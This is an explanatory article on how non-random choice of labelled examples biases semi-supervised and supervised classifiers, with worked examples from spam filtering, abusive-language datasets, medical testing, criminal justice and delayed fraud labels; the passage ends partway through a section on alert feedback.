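# How non-random selection of labelled examples makes semi-supervised models learn spurious regularities

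## What does semi-supervised learning assume about which examples are labelled?

Semi-supervised learning is a family of methods for training a classifier when only a small part of the data is labelled with its correct class. A spam filter is a typical case. An email provider may have a few thousand messages that reviewers have marked as spam or legitimate, and several million more that nobody has read. The reviewed messages are the labelled set, for which the provider has both the features (the words, the sender, the links) and the correct class. The rest are the unlabelled pool, for which it has only the features. The pool is usually far larger than the labelled set because reviewing messages is expensive and storing them is cheap, so semi-supervised methods are designed to use the pool in training as well.

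The provider wants a filter that works on all the mail it will handle, and the distribution of that mail is the target distribution. Whether the filter works on that mail depends partly on why reviewers read those few thousand messages and not others, and that reason can't be found in the messages themselves.

### How the unlabelled pool enters training

A single unread message carries no direct information about its class, but a large number of them show how messages cluster. This helps if similar messages tend to belong to the same class. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, call this the smoothness assumption, under which two examples in the same dense region should share a class. The boundary between classes should therefore run where examples are sparse.

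The oldest way to exploit this is pseudo-labelling, also known as self-training. The provider trains a filter on the labelled set and runs it over the pool. When the filter gives a class a probability above some threshold, the training program treats that prediction as a label. It adds the pseudo-labelled messages to the training data, retrains the filter, and repeats until no remaining message passes the threshold. A message that closely matches ten confirmed lottery scams is labelled "spam" this way, and if it contains a phrase that none of the ten had, the retrained filter can learn to treat that phrase as a sign of spam. The threshold matters because, as Amini and colleagues point out, pseudo-labelling the whole pool at once would reproduce the original classifier.

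Consistency regularisation needs no separate labelling step. The training program takes an unlabelled message, makes a small change that should not affect its class, such as swapping a few words for synonyms, and penalises the model if its two predictions differ. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines this with pseudo-labels for images. The model predicts a class for a slightly shifted or flipped picture. If the prediction's probability is at least 0.95, the model is trained to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy of the picture. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten equally common classes, the method reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. The set of 40 had four labels per class, so its class proportions were correct by design.

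The remaining approach spreads labels along a graph in which each message is a node and each edge is weighted by how similar its two messages are. Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced one such method, label propagation, in 2002. As *Semi-Supervised Learning by Label Gradient Alignment* (2019) describes it, every unlabelled node repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' labels until the values settle. An unlabelled message whose neighbours are five known scams and one newsletter ends up labelled mostly as spam.

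These ideas still organise the field. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, sorts its semi-supervised methods under much the same headings, and *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) describes consistency regularisation as the dominant family. But most practitioners now start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge general dataset. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested four semi-supervised methods on six image datasets with two such models, and found that fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often did as well. They gave every class the same number of labels, so they did not test biased selection. But if the unlabelled pool adds little, most of what the model learns about the task comes from the labelled set,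 and how that set was selected matters even more.

### Three ways for a label to be missing

Semi-supervised learning usually assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the examples. Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023) say in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* that most semi-supervised methods assume features and classes each have the same distribution in the labelled set and the unlabelled pool. Recent statistical work often makes the same assumption. For example, *Bayesian Semi-supervised Inference via a Debiased Modeling Approach* (2025) treats the absent labels as "missing completely at random".

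That phrase comes from the statistician Donald Rubin's classification of missing data. To state the classification for labels, let x be the features of an example, y its class, and S a selection indicator that equals 1 if the example received a label and 0 if it did not. The propensity, P(S=1 | x, y), is the probability that an example with those features and that class receives a label.

- **Missing completely at random.** The propensity is the same for every example. The provider draws messages by lottery and reviewers read whatever comes up.
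- **Missing at random.** The propensity depends on the observed features and on nothing else. Reviewers read one in ten of the messages with an attachment and one in a thousand of those without, with a lottery inside each group.
- **Missing not at random.** The propensity depends on the class even after the features are known. Labels come mostly from recipients who press a "report spam" button. Two delivery notices may look identical to the filter, but one recipient did order a parcel and the other did not, and only the second complains.

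The term "missing at random" is misleading, since a labelled set full of attachments isn't random in the everyday sense. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, complained that the literature had used it inconsistently. Whether labels are missing at random also depends on which data the model uses. Suppose reviewers choose messages by the sender's payment history, and the filter uses only the text. If payment history helps to predict spam beyond what the text reveals, the labels are missing not at random for the filter, even though the reviewers chose messages using only recorded data.

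*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. For methods based on the likelihood (the probability that a model gives to the observed data), it is enough that the data are missing at random and that the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from those of the model. Sportisse and colleagues apply this to labels. If the propensity does not depend on the class, it enters the likelihood as the same factor for every class and drops out when one fits the classifier. If it does depend on the class, the factor remains, and a classifier fitted without it is generally wrong.

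Earlier theory on semi-supervised learning mostly assumed that the pattern of missing labels was ignorable. *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* (2019) objected that experts often assign labels by hand, so which labels are missing may reflect which cases they found hard. Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025) argue in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* that methods such as FixMatch weight each unlabelled example by the model's uncertainty about it, which resembles a missing-at-random mechanism more than a missing-completely-at-random one. This seems a fair description of the weights, but they come from a classifier already shaped by the labelled set and contain no information about how anyone chose which messages to read.

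### What selection does to the class probabilities

The size of the distortion follows from the definition of conditional probability. Among examples with features x, the share that are both labelled and of class y is P(y | x) × P(S=1 | x, y). Dividing by the share that are labelled at all gives the class probabilities inside the labelled set:

P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

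A model can learn the left side from labelled examples, but the provider wants to know P(y | x). The fraction compares the propensity for class y with the average propensity at the same x. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko, 2023) gives the same relation for the joint distribution of features and class.

Take 1,000 messages with the same features, of which 10% are spam. Suppose each spam message has a 0.5 chance of getting a label, because recipients report about half of them, and each legitimate message has a 0.05 chance. The expected counts are:

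| | All messages | Labelled set | Unlabelled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Share that is spam | 10% | 53% | 5.5% |

In the formula, P(S=1 | x) is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the share of spam among the labelled messages is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.095, or about 0.53. A filter that fits the labelled set perfectly will rate these messages as more likely spam than not, and nine in ten of those it blocks will be legitimate. The odds of spam rise from 1:9 to 10:9 because the probability of being labelled is ten times as high for spam as for legitimate mail. Collecting more labels in the same way does not change that ratio, so it does not help.

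If the propensity depends only on x, then P(S=1 | x, y) equals P(S=1 | x), the fraction is 1, and the distortion vanishes. *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula but states the harmless case as one where labelling is independent of the class. The algebra instead requires labelling to be independent of the class given the features. To see the difference under the attachment rule, suppose one message in ten has an attachment, and 30% of those are spam against 5% of the rest. Spam then makes up 7.5% of all mail but about 28% of the labelled set, so labelling and class are correlated. Yet the spam rate among labelled messages is still 30% for those with an attachment and 5% for those without.

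The attachment rule produces covariate shift, in which feature values ("covariates" in statistics) are more or less common in the labelled set than in the target distribution, but P(y | x) stays the same. In class-prior shift, the classes become more or less common while P(x | y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same, so P(y | x) changes. This happens when the propensity depends only on the class, as it would if recipients reported half of all spam regardless of what it looked like. Class proportions can't identify class-prior shift on their own, because covariate shift changed them too in the attachment example.

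Under pure class-prior shift, every message's odds of being spam rise by the same factor, so the filter overestimates all of them but still ranks messages in the right order. When the propensity depends on features and class together, the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose 10% of messages are spam whether or not they contain the word "invoice". Recipients watch for fake invoices, so for messages with that word the propensities are 0.5 for spam and 0.05 for legitimate mail, while for all other messages both are 0.05. In the labelled set, 53% of the invoice messages are spam, compared with 10% of the others. The word strongly predicts spam there only because recipients report spam more often when it contains the word. This is a spurious regularity, meaning a link between features and class that holds in the labelled set but not in the target distribution.

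Covariate shift is milder than this, but it can still cause problems. The formula doesn't cover messages that reviewers never read, because P(S=1 | x) is zero for them. A method may also rely on the random-sample assumption for more than P(y | x). *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* (Liu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-dimensional example in which labels were missing at random and the data formed two clusters that did not match the classes. Standard self-training used the unlabelled points aggressively and became severely overconfident in the regions without labels, where it also classified badly.

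Non-random labelling can sometimes be an advantage. *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (Wang, Wu and McLachlan, 2026) studies the case in which the chance of a missing label depends on how uncertain the correct classification is, given the features. The missing labels then show roughly where the classes overlap. Rubin's second condition fails here because the missingness process and the classifier share parameters, and a model fitted to both can locate the boundary more precisely than one fitted to a fully labelled dataset. However, the main result requires a correct model of the missingness process, and even the paper's analysis of incorrect models assumes that labels are missing at random, so it would not cover the "report spam" button.

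### Correct labels on unrepresentative examples

All 95 labels in the table above (50 spam and 45 legitimate) are correct. If a second team rechecked them, it would find no errors, and the labelled set would still be 53% spam.

Wrong labels are a separate problem, usually called label noise. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 messages but mark 5% of each class incorrectly. They would mark 95 of the 100 spam messages as spam, along with 45 of the 900 legitimate ones, so spam would appear to make up 14% of the messages instead of 10%. Rechecking the labels would fix this, but it would not fix a selection problem, which comes from the 905 messages that have no labels to recheck. Selection can also lead to wrong labels in pseudo-labelling, where a classifier trained on correct but unrepresentative labels can assign incorrect ones to the pool.

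Statistics and econometrics dealt with selection bias long before machine learning did. The economist James Heckman wanted to estimate women's labour supply, but the data recorded wages only for women with jobs, who may differ systematically from women without them. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) showed how to correct ordinary regression for this. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) put the problem in machine-learning terms and examined how it affects several well-known classifiers. *Binary Classification under Sample Selection Bias* (2008) suggests that machine learning took up the problem late because one can always blame the bias on a bad choice of training set, which makes it look like the practitioner's mistake rather than a research problem.

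In many applications, nobody can choose a better labelled set. In *Shift-Robust GNNs*, Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021) describe biased labelled sets they had met while working with graph neural networks, which classify each item in a graph by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Sometimes a fixed heuristic picked the items to label, and sometimes human analysts picked them one by one, using their knowledge of the domain. In other cases the labels arrived late, so the data had changed between labelling and use. Zhu and colleagues usefully treat these as sources of one problem, in which the labelled set is not a random sample and the model fits regularities peculiar to it. Their formal analysis, which they support with experiments on deliberately biased training sets, covers only part of this problem. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the network's internal representation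 of an item has the same relationship to the item's class in the labelled set as elsewhere. If an analyst looks for abusers using clues that the network does not have, that relationship can also differ between the labelled set and the rest of the data.

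## How do heuristics and human choices make the labelled set unrepresentative?

However rules or people choose which examples to label, the labels are missing at random only if the model's inputs include everything relevant that guided the choice.

Abusive language is the best-documented case. Abusive posts are rare, so dataset builders search for them by keyword, topic, rule or score, which is called focused sampling. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. For 73 datasets, the builders searched for keywords or hashtags; for 26, they collected what people wrote on particular pages or to particular accounts; for 25, they collected the posts of particular users; and for 7, they kept posts that an existing model scored above a threshold. Forty-seven datasets combined several methods.

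### Rules that depend only on the text

A keyword search selects posts by their text, which is also the input to a text classifier. Posts with identical text are equally likely to be labelled whatever their class, so the labels are missing at random. In theory, keyword search should therefore leave P(y | x) unchanged, but there are two caveats.

When posts are selected for labelling by keyword search, those without any of the keywords have no chance of being labelled, so the labelled set contains no evidence about abuse that avoids those words. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes an example, MMHS150K, a collection of tweets with images that its builders gathered by searching for hate keywords. Almost every text contains such a keyword, so the collection has very few posts in which a harmless-looking caption becomes hateful because of the picture.

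The guarantee also applies only to the complete text, while a classifier learns from parts of it. Labels that are missing at random given the whole post can be missing not at random given one word of it. Suppose 100,000 posts mention football. Of these, 1,000 also contain a phrase that the dataset builder searched for, and 600 of those are abusive. Among the other 99,000, 1% are abusive. About 1.6% of all football posts are therefore abusive, but the labelled set includes only the 1,000 that matched the search, of which 60% are abusive. That rate is correct for posts that contain both "football" and the search phrase but far too high for football posts in general, and nobody can detect this from the labelled set alone because every post in it matched some search.

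Dataset builders have recently started to replace keyword filters with language models. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which built a dataset of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, rejected keyword filtering because it captures mainly explicit abuse. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters screened 77,603 comments and marked 16.8% as sexist. Annotators then received a mix of marked and unmarked comments in which marked ones were overrepresented. This seems better than a keyword filter because sexist comments that the model missed still had some chance of being labelled.

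*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in online discussions, used GPT-4o to select the roughly 10% of threads that looked toxic. Its builders reasoned that this screen would keep most of the real toxicity because language models tend to call too much text toxic. But *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that such false alarms were most strongly associated with political themes, so a set screened this way probably contains too many political comments. Human annotators can still label those comments correctly, but they have little chance to correct the model when it misses toxicity.

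Active learning also selects posts by their text. A program trains a classifier on the labels collected so far, selects the posts with the least certain predictions for annotators to label, and repeats. The chance that a post is labelled depends on the text and the earlier labels, so the labels are still missing at random. But if the classifier makes wrong predictions with high confidence about some kind of abuse, the program will rarely select those posts, and their propensity is close to zero.

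### People who know more than the model

Analysts investigating a known campaign work outwards from a few confirmed cases. Suppose a bank tips off a fraud team about a ring that sells fake concert tickets, and the team labels every account it can connect to the ring. If it connects them through links or phrases that are also in the classifier's input, the labels are missing at random, although they cover only a narrow part of all fraud. If the team relies on details from the bank's tip, the labels are missing not at random. Either way, most of the labelled fraud comes from one group of people, so that group's incidental habits, such as its working hours or favourite bands, will correlate with fraud in the labelled set. Collecting posts from selected users carries a similar risk.

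User reports produce labels that are missing not at random when the report itself supplies the label, as with the "report spam" button. Reports can also influence which examples are labelled without supplying the labels. A large set of Wikipedia comments, which became the basis of a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, combined a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked after reports of personal attacks. Annotators then labelled all the comments. If they judged each comment by its text alone, the label did not depend on the author's history once the text was known, so the labels are roughly missing at random.

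Volunteers who tag photographs may label cats and ignore moths. If the chance of a tag depends only on the animal, this is class-prior shift, and the labels are missing not at random. People also favour easy cases, and the type of missingness this causes is harder to determine. A model can in principle account for blur that makes a photograph hard to label, because the blur is visible in the image. But an expert may also skip a case because of doubts that can't be detected from the features.

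Dataset builders sometimes remove hard cases after the labelling. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators per country to judge YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. The annotators marked whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether its stance was negative, positive or neutral. No two annotators agreed about the stance of 362 gender-related comments, and the stance benchmark omits these. Most of them (306) came from Nigeria, where they made up 19% of the gender-related comments. One example is "man must hustle", which can be a plain description or a stereotype. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore under-represents the most contested cases. Detectors probably also do worst on these cases. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of randomly chosen tweets, found that annotators had disagreed more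 often about the hateful tweets that detectors missed than about hateful tweets in general.

Doctors test the patients who seem ill. They judge this partly from the medical record and partly from things it often leaves out, such as how much pain a patient is in or how sick the patient looks. Among patients with identical records, those a doctor chose to test are therefore more likely to have the disease. The labels are missing not at random, and a model trained on tested patients will overestimate the risk for the rest.

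In criminal justice, selection can cause the opposite error. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if the judge grants release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, in which the observed outcomes depend on earlier human decisions. If judges detain people who seem unreliable for reasons not recorded in the file, released defendants are safer than detained ones with the same file, and a model trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk for those in jail. The same problem arises in lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Fraud alerts are similar because investigators check only the payments that a system flagged. A hospital could in principle fill the gap by testing more patients, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done on release.

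*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when the file is complete and labels are therefore missing at random. For example, if no judge ever releases defendants with a certain kind of record, their probability of release is zero and there are no outcomes to reweight. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the selective labels problem as the core difficulty in testing an AI system with data from the human decisions it is meant to improve, and welcomes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for estimating performance despite it.

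### How "football" became a sign of abuse

The best-known demonstration of how focused sampling affects a classifier is *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019), which compared six public datasets. None was a pure random sample, because abuse is rare. By an estimate the paper cites, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. The most widely used of the six datasets, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, contains about 5,700 abusive tweets. To find that many by random sampling, annotators would have had to read about 190,000 tweets at the upper estimate and 5.7 million at the lower. For *HateDay*, a later study, annotators labelled 240,000 randomly chosen tweets, each three times, and found that on average 0.7% were hateful. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya included 31 hateful ones.

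Three of the six datasets used what Wiegand and colleagues call boosted random sampling, in which the builders take a random sample and then raise the share of abuse, as with the blocked Wikipedia users. For the other three, the builders picked topics or search terms likely to attract abuse, without starting from a random sample. To compare the datasets fairly, Wiegand and colleagues reduced every labelling scheme to "abuse" and "no abuse" and trained the same classifier, FastText, on each dataset. All the datasets except Kaggle are named after their first authors.

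| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Sampling | Explicit | F1, same dataset | Mean F1, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | Topic or query | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
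| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | Topic or query | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | Topic or query | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

"Explicit" is the share of abusive posts that contain at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of posts assigned to the class that belong there) with recall (the share of posts in the class that the classifier finds). The table gives the average F1 score over both classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. A classifier that labelled every Kaggle comment harmless would score about 47.

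Across five of the datasets, scores tend to be lower where less of the abuse is explicit, as one would expect, because sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to recognise than insults. Waseem does not fit this pattern, since the classifier scored 80.5 even though fewer than half of the dataset's abusive tweets contain an abusive word.

To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs in abusive posts than it would if word and class were unrelated. In the Founta data, the top ten are all swear words, slurs or insults. In the Waseem data, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" is eighth. Waseem and Hovy's search terms had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and many of those were sexist. The other two topic-selected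 datasets are Warner and Kumar. In Warner, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the most predictive words because of the prejudice that Jews control the media, and in Kumar, ordinary Arabic first names correlate with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues then ran the Waseem-trained classifier on 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were false alarms. This is the paper's most convincing result because it shows that the link between "football" and abuse fails on tweets that nobody had selected for abuse.

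They also measured how much such words raised the classifier's score. They removed 25 of the 100 words most associated with abuse, choosing ones that seemed unrelated to it, then trained and tested on the Waseem data again. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. These results are harder to interpret than those from the 500 tweets, because deleting any predictive words lowers the score, even words that would also predict abuse in other data. The drops probably also understate the problem, because the cut-off at 100 was arbitrary and other misleading words remained.

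The dataset was also biased towards a few authors. Two users had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one user had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier that learned that user's style and favourite subjects could find nearly all the racist tweets in the dataset without learning much about racism. Two other research groups had already published detectors that used information about authors and had tested them only on the Waseem data, where that information was bound to help.

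In the last test, Wiegand and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Classifiers transferred fairly well among the three boosted random samples, with F1 scores between 70 and 86. Those trained on one topic-selected dataset and tested on another scored between 53 and 62. Waseem had the largest average drop of the six datasets, at 22 points, which fits the suspicion that its within-dataset score was inflated. But Kumar, which was also selected by topic, lost only 8 points on average, less than any of the boosted random samples, so sampling alone doesn't explain the pattern. The datasets also differ in platform, in the kind of abuse they contain and in what annotators counted as abuse, and cross-dataset scores reflect all of these differences.

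### Both strategies on the same source

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed one of these confounders by applying both sampling strategies to the same text. They drew three random subsets of 20,000 posts from each of two Kaggle collections, the Wikipedia comments and a set of 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments. They treated these subsets as boosted random samples because of how the collections were created. From each collection they then drew three more subsets of the same size, using only posts that contained topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". They trained and tested a support vector machine classifier within each subset. The table shows the average F1 for the abusive class.

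| | Boosted random | Topic words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 | 13.6 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 | 4.9 |
| Difference | 31.9 | 23.1 | |

Selecting by topic made abuse harder to detect in both collections, but changing the source had at least about twice the effect. Razo and Kübler conclude that the text source can matter more than the sampling strategy, and these scores support that. But they understate the difference between strategies when they put it at about 1%. That figure describes the F1 for non-abusive posts, which is above 95 in every case and is a poor measure of how well abuse is detected.

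They also cast doubt on the "explicit" column in the earlier comparison. The lexicon used for that column matched 91% of the abusive posts in their Wikipedia sample, but also 77% of the non-abusive ones. With a shorter list that three native speakers had checked, the explicit share was 64% under random sampling and 65% under topic sampling. So, at least on Wikipedia, the amount of explicit abuse can't explain why topic samples were harder.

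But Razo and Kübler measured how hard each sample is to classify, and a biased sample can look easier than the real task. They always tested a classifier on posts chosen in the same way as its training posts, so a misleading word would have raised the score. This may have happened when they narrowed the topic to Civil Comments posts that mention "Trump" and F1 for abuse rose from 28.9 to 38.9. They suggest that the higher share of abuse in those posts (13.6% against 9.3%) may account for the rise, but so might regularities peculiar to arguments about Trump. A test on randomly chosen comments could have separated the two explanations, but Razo and Kübler left training and testing on differently sampled data to future work. Their results therefore weaken the comparison between Wiegand and colleagues' six datasets but do not bear on the 500 football tweets.

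### Newer data and newer models

FastText and support vector machines learn about language only from their training data. Current language models are pretrained on a lot of text about football before they are given any labels, so they might be less likely to learn spurious regularities from the labelled set.

Hate speech classifiers still lose accuracy when the dataset changes. In *xList-Hate* (2026), a BERT model trained on the HateXplain dataset reached an AUC of 0.87 on that dataset and an average of 0.69 on four others. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Larger models narrow the gap. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) obtained better cross-dataset scores than earlier work by building classifiers on the text representations of newer language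 models. Differences in how the datasets define hate speech and which platforms they draw from account for an unknown part of the remaining gap, as they do for the older cross-dataset scores.

*HateDay* has the advantage of a random test set. Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available detectors on their random tweets and on existing academic datasets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on the academic datasets. Part of this gap arises because hateful tweets are much rarer in the random sample, and a detector that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets. The differences between the twelve samples (eight languages and four countries) are more informative. Detectors did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a correlation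 of 0.76). Political hate was one mismatch, being far more common in most of the samples than in academic datasets. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. With only twelve samples, these results are suggestive at best, but they are what one would expect if the choice of examples matters more than their number.

A model that classifies posts from written instructions, without training on any labelled set, can't learn a spurious regularity from one, but it can still do badly on representative data. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that GPT-5.1, used in this way, caught most hate speech only when its precision was very low.

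Focused sampling can also inflate such a model's test scores. For each country, the *GENDIS* data contain 1,500 comments chosen by keyword, 1,500 chosen at random and 200 without any keyword. GPT-5.4 recognised references to gender with an F1 of 0.84 on both the full set and the random comments alone, but its F1 for stance was 0.64 on the full set and 0.53 on the random comments. The mix of comments probably explains much of the gap in stance scores. GPT-5.4 was better at negative comments than at the other two kinds, and negative comments made up 46% of those with an agreed stance in the full set but only 18% in the random part. The F1 for stance of SetFit, a small classifier that Koch and colleagues trained on their own labels, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. However, its training data included random comments, so we cannot tell from this how it would have done after training on keyword-chosen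 comments alone.

Silcock and Löwe (2026) come closest to a controlled experiment in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. To imitate a keyword search, they started with 50 hateful comments that all targeted Muslims, plus 50 other comments. They added 1,000 labelled comments over ten rounds, then tested whether the final model recognised hatred of Jews, Christians and other groups missing from the starting set. They repeated each run 25 times.

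| How the 1,000 comments were chosen | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against omitted groups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% |
| Least certain first | 10% | 2% |
| Least like the labelled set first | 53% | 55% |

With random additions, the model found about half of the hatred against Muslims and a sixth of the rest, so pretraining had not cancelled the bias of the starting set. Selecting the comments the model was least certain about for labelling gave the worst result. Silcock and Löwe explain that a model trained on hatred of one group confidently classifies hatred of the others as harmless, so this strategy seldom selects it. This is probably part of the reason, but the same strategy also did badly from an unbiased start, finding only 5% of all the hate speech. The best strategy, discriminative active learning, trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled comments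 from unlabelled ones and selects those that look least like the labelled set. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 targeted the omitted groups.

On an easier task the bias mostly disappeared. When the model had to find world news and sports articles but started with only world news, recall on sports reached 86% to 91% with every active strategy, compared with 56% for random additions. Silcock and Löwe suggest that sports articles are so distinctive that a few labels are enough to learn them. On hate speech, by contrast, precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy. Their experiments used a single small model and an artificially extreme starting set. None of these studies fine-tuned a much larger model on keyword-chosen posts alone and tested it on a random sample, which would show whether it learns the same bias.

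## What happens when labels arrive late, or only for cases the system flags?

In fraud and malware detection, which examples are labelled also depends on time. A bank may authorise a payment on 1 March and learn on 20 April that the cardholder disputes it. Label latency, or verification latency, is the delay between when an example appears and when its correct label arrives. On any given day, the selection indicator S equals 1 for payments whose labels have arrived and 0 for the rest. Anything that makes an example's label arrive sooner therefore makes that example more likely to be in the labelled set.

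### Old labels, fast labels and wrong labels

When labels arrive late, the labelled set describes an older period. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *TRIDENT-Seq*, a paper on fraud detection at the payments company Ant International, that chargebacks (reversals of disputed payments) can arrive months after the transaction. Fraudsters may have changed their methods by then. Deploying a new model adds to the delay. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report that the bank BGL BNP Paribas typically needs 10 days to obtain labels and another 28 to deploy a model, so a new model goes live with no training data from the previous 38 days. The researchers also studied drift detectors, which trigger retraining when the data seem to have changed, and found that tests that ignore these delays overstate the detectors' benefit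 by up to 39.86%.

Delayed labelling also over-represents cases that people discover quickly. Suppose half of all card frauds empty an account, which victims report after 5 days on average, and half are small monthly charges, which they report after 60. If both delays follow an exponential distribution, then 30 days after the frauds occur, the bank knows of nearly all the emptied accounts but only 39% of the small charges. Emptied accounts then make up 72% of the known frauds. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also warns that fraud labels that arrive early may not represent all outcomes.

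The remaining effect is that undiscovered positives enter the data as negatives. Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments but don't confirm genuine ones, so banks choose a cut-off and record every payment still undisputed by then as genuine. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and that reports arrive after an exponential delay with a mean of 30 days. The chance that a fraud is still unreported after 7 days is e^(−7/30), or about 0.79.

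| Cut-off | Frauds reported | Frauds recorded as genuine | Share of frauds mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 42 | 158 | 79% |
| 30 days | 126 | 74 | 37% |
| 90 days | 190 | 10 | 5% |

With the 7-day cut-off, 99.8% of labels are correct, but about four in five frauds are mislabelled as legitimate. These immature negatives are a form of label noise, and waiting longer removes most of them. The example assumes, however, that somebody eventually reports every fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes fraud labels as systematically incomplete as well as weeks to months late, and waiting longer does not correct the labels of frauds that nobody reports.

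Immature negatives do more harm when the delay is related to the features. If all frauds have the same delay distribution, a 7-day cut-off reduces every payment's apparent fraud probability to 21% of its true value, and a model can still rank the payments correctly. But the two kinds of fraud above have different delays, so with a 30-day cut-off the bank records 61% of the fraudulent monthly charges as genuine, compared with fewer than 1% of the emptied accounts. A model trained on these labels underestimates the fraud risk of small monthly charges.

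Tittelfitz (2023), who works on fraud prevention at Amazon Web Services, calls this problem "label maturity" in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*. An account's attributes are visible as soon as someone creates it, but the behaviour that reveals fraud may follow days or weeks later. Tittelfitz reports that the team's models generally tolerate the resulting label noise in training. The noise did more harm in testing, where undetected fraud in the test labels raised the apparent false-positive rate by as much as 190% above the true one.

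Waiting for labels to mature makes them more accurate but also older. In malware detection, labels often come from antivirus programs, which may take 20 or 30 days to settle on a label for a new threat, according to Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) in *Machine Learning (In) Security*. *SEED* (2026), a malware detector that repeatedly retrains on a store of past examples, keeps newly labelled ones out of that store for 1, 3 or 11 months. Its developers had found that wrongly labelled examples in the store did lasting damage because each round of retraining reused them.

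A bank can also estimate how many frauds are still unreported by using a maturation curve, which shows the share of frauds that people have reported after each number of days. If people normally report 21% within a week, 42 reports in the first week imply about 200 frauds in total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that this works only while reporting habits are stable. If the mean delay fell from 30 days to 20, the same 200 frauds would produce 59 reports in the first week, and a bank using the old curve would estimate about 280 frauds.

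### Labels from the system's own alerts

A fraud team can get some labels within a day by checking suspicious payments itself. These labels, known as alert feedback, exist only for payments the current system flagged. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) formally described this process in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* and tested it on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent.

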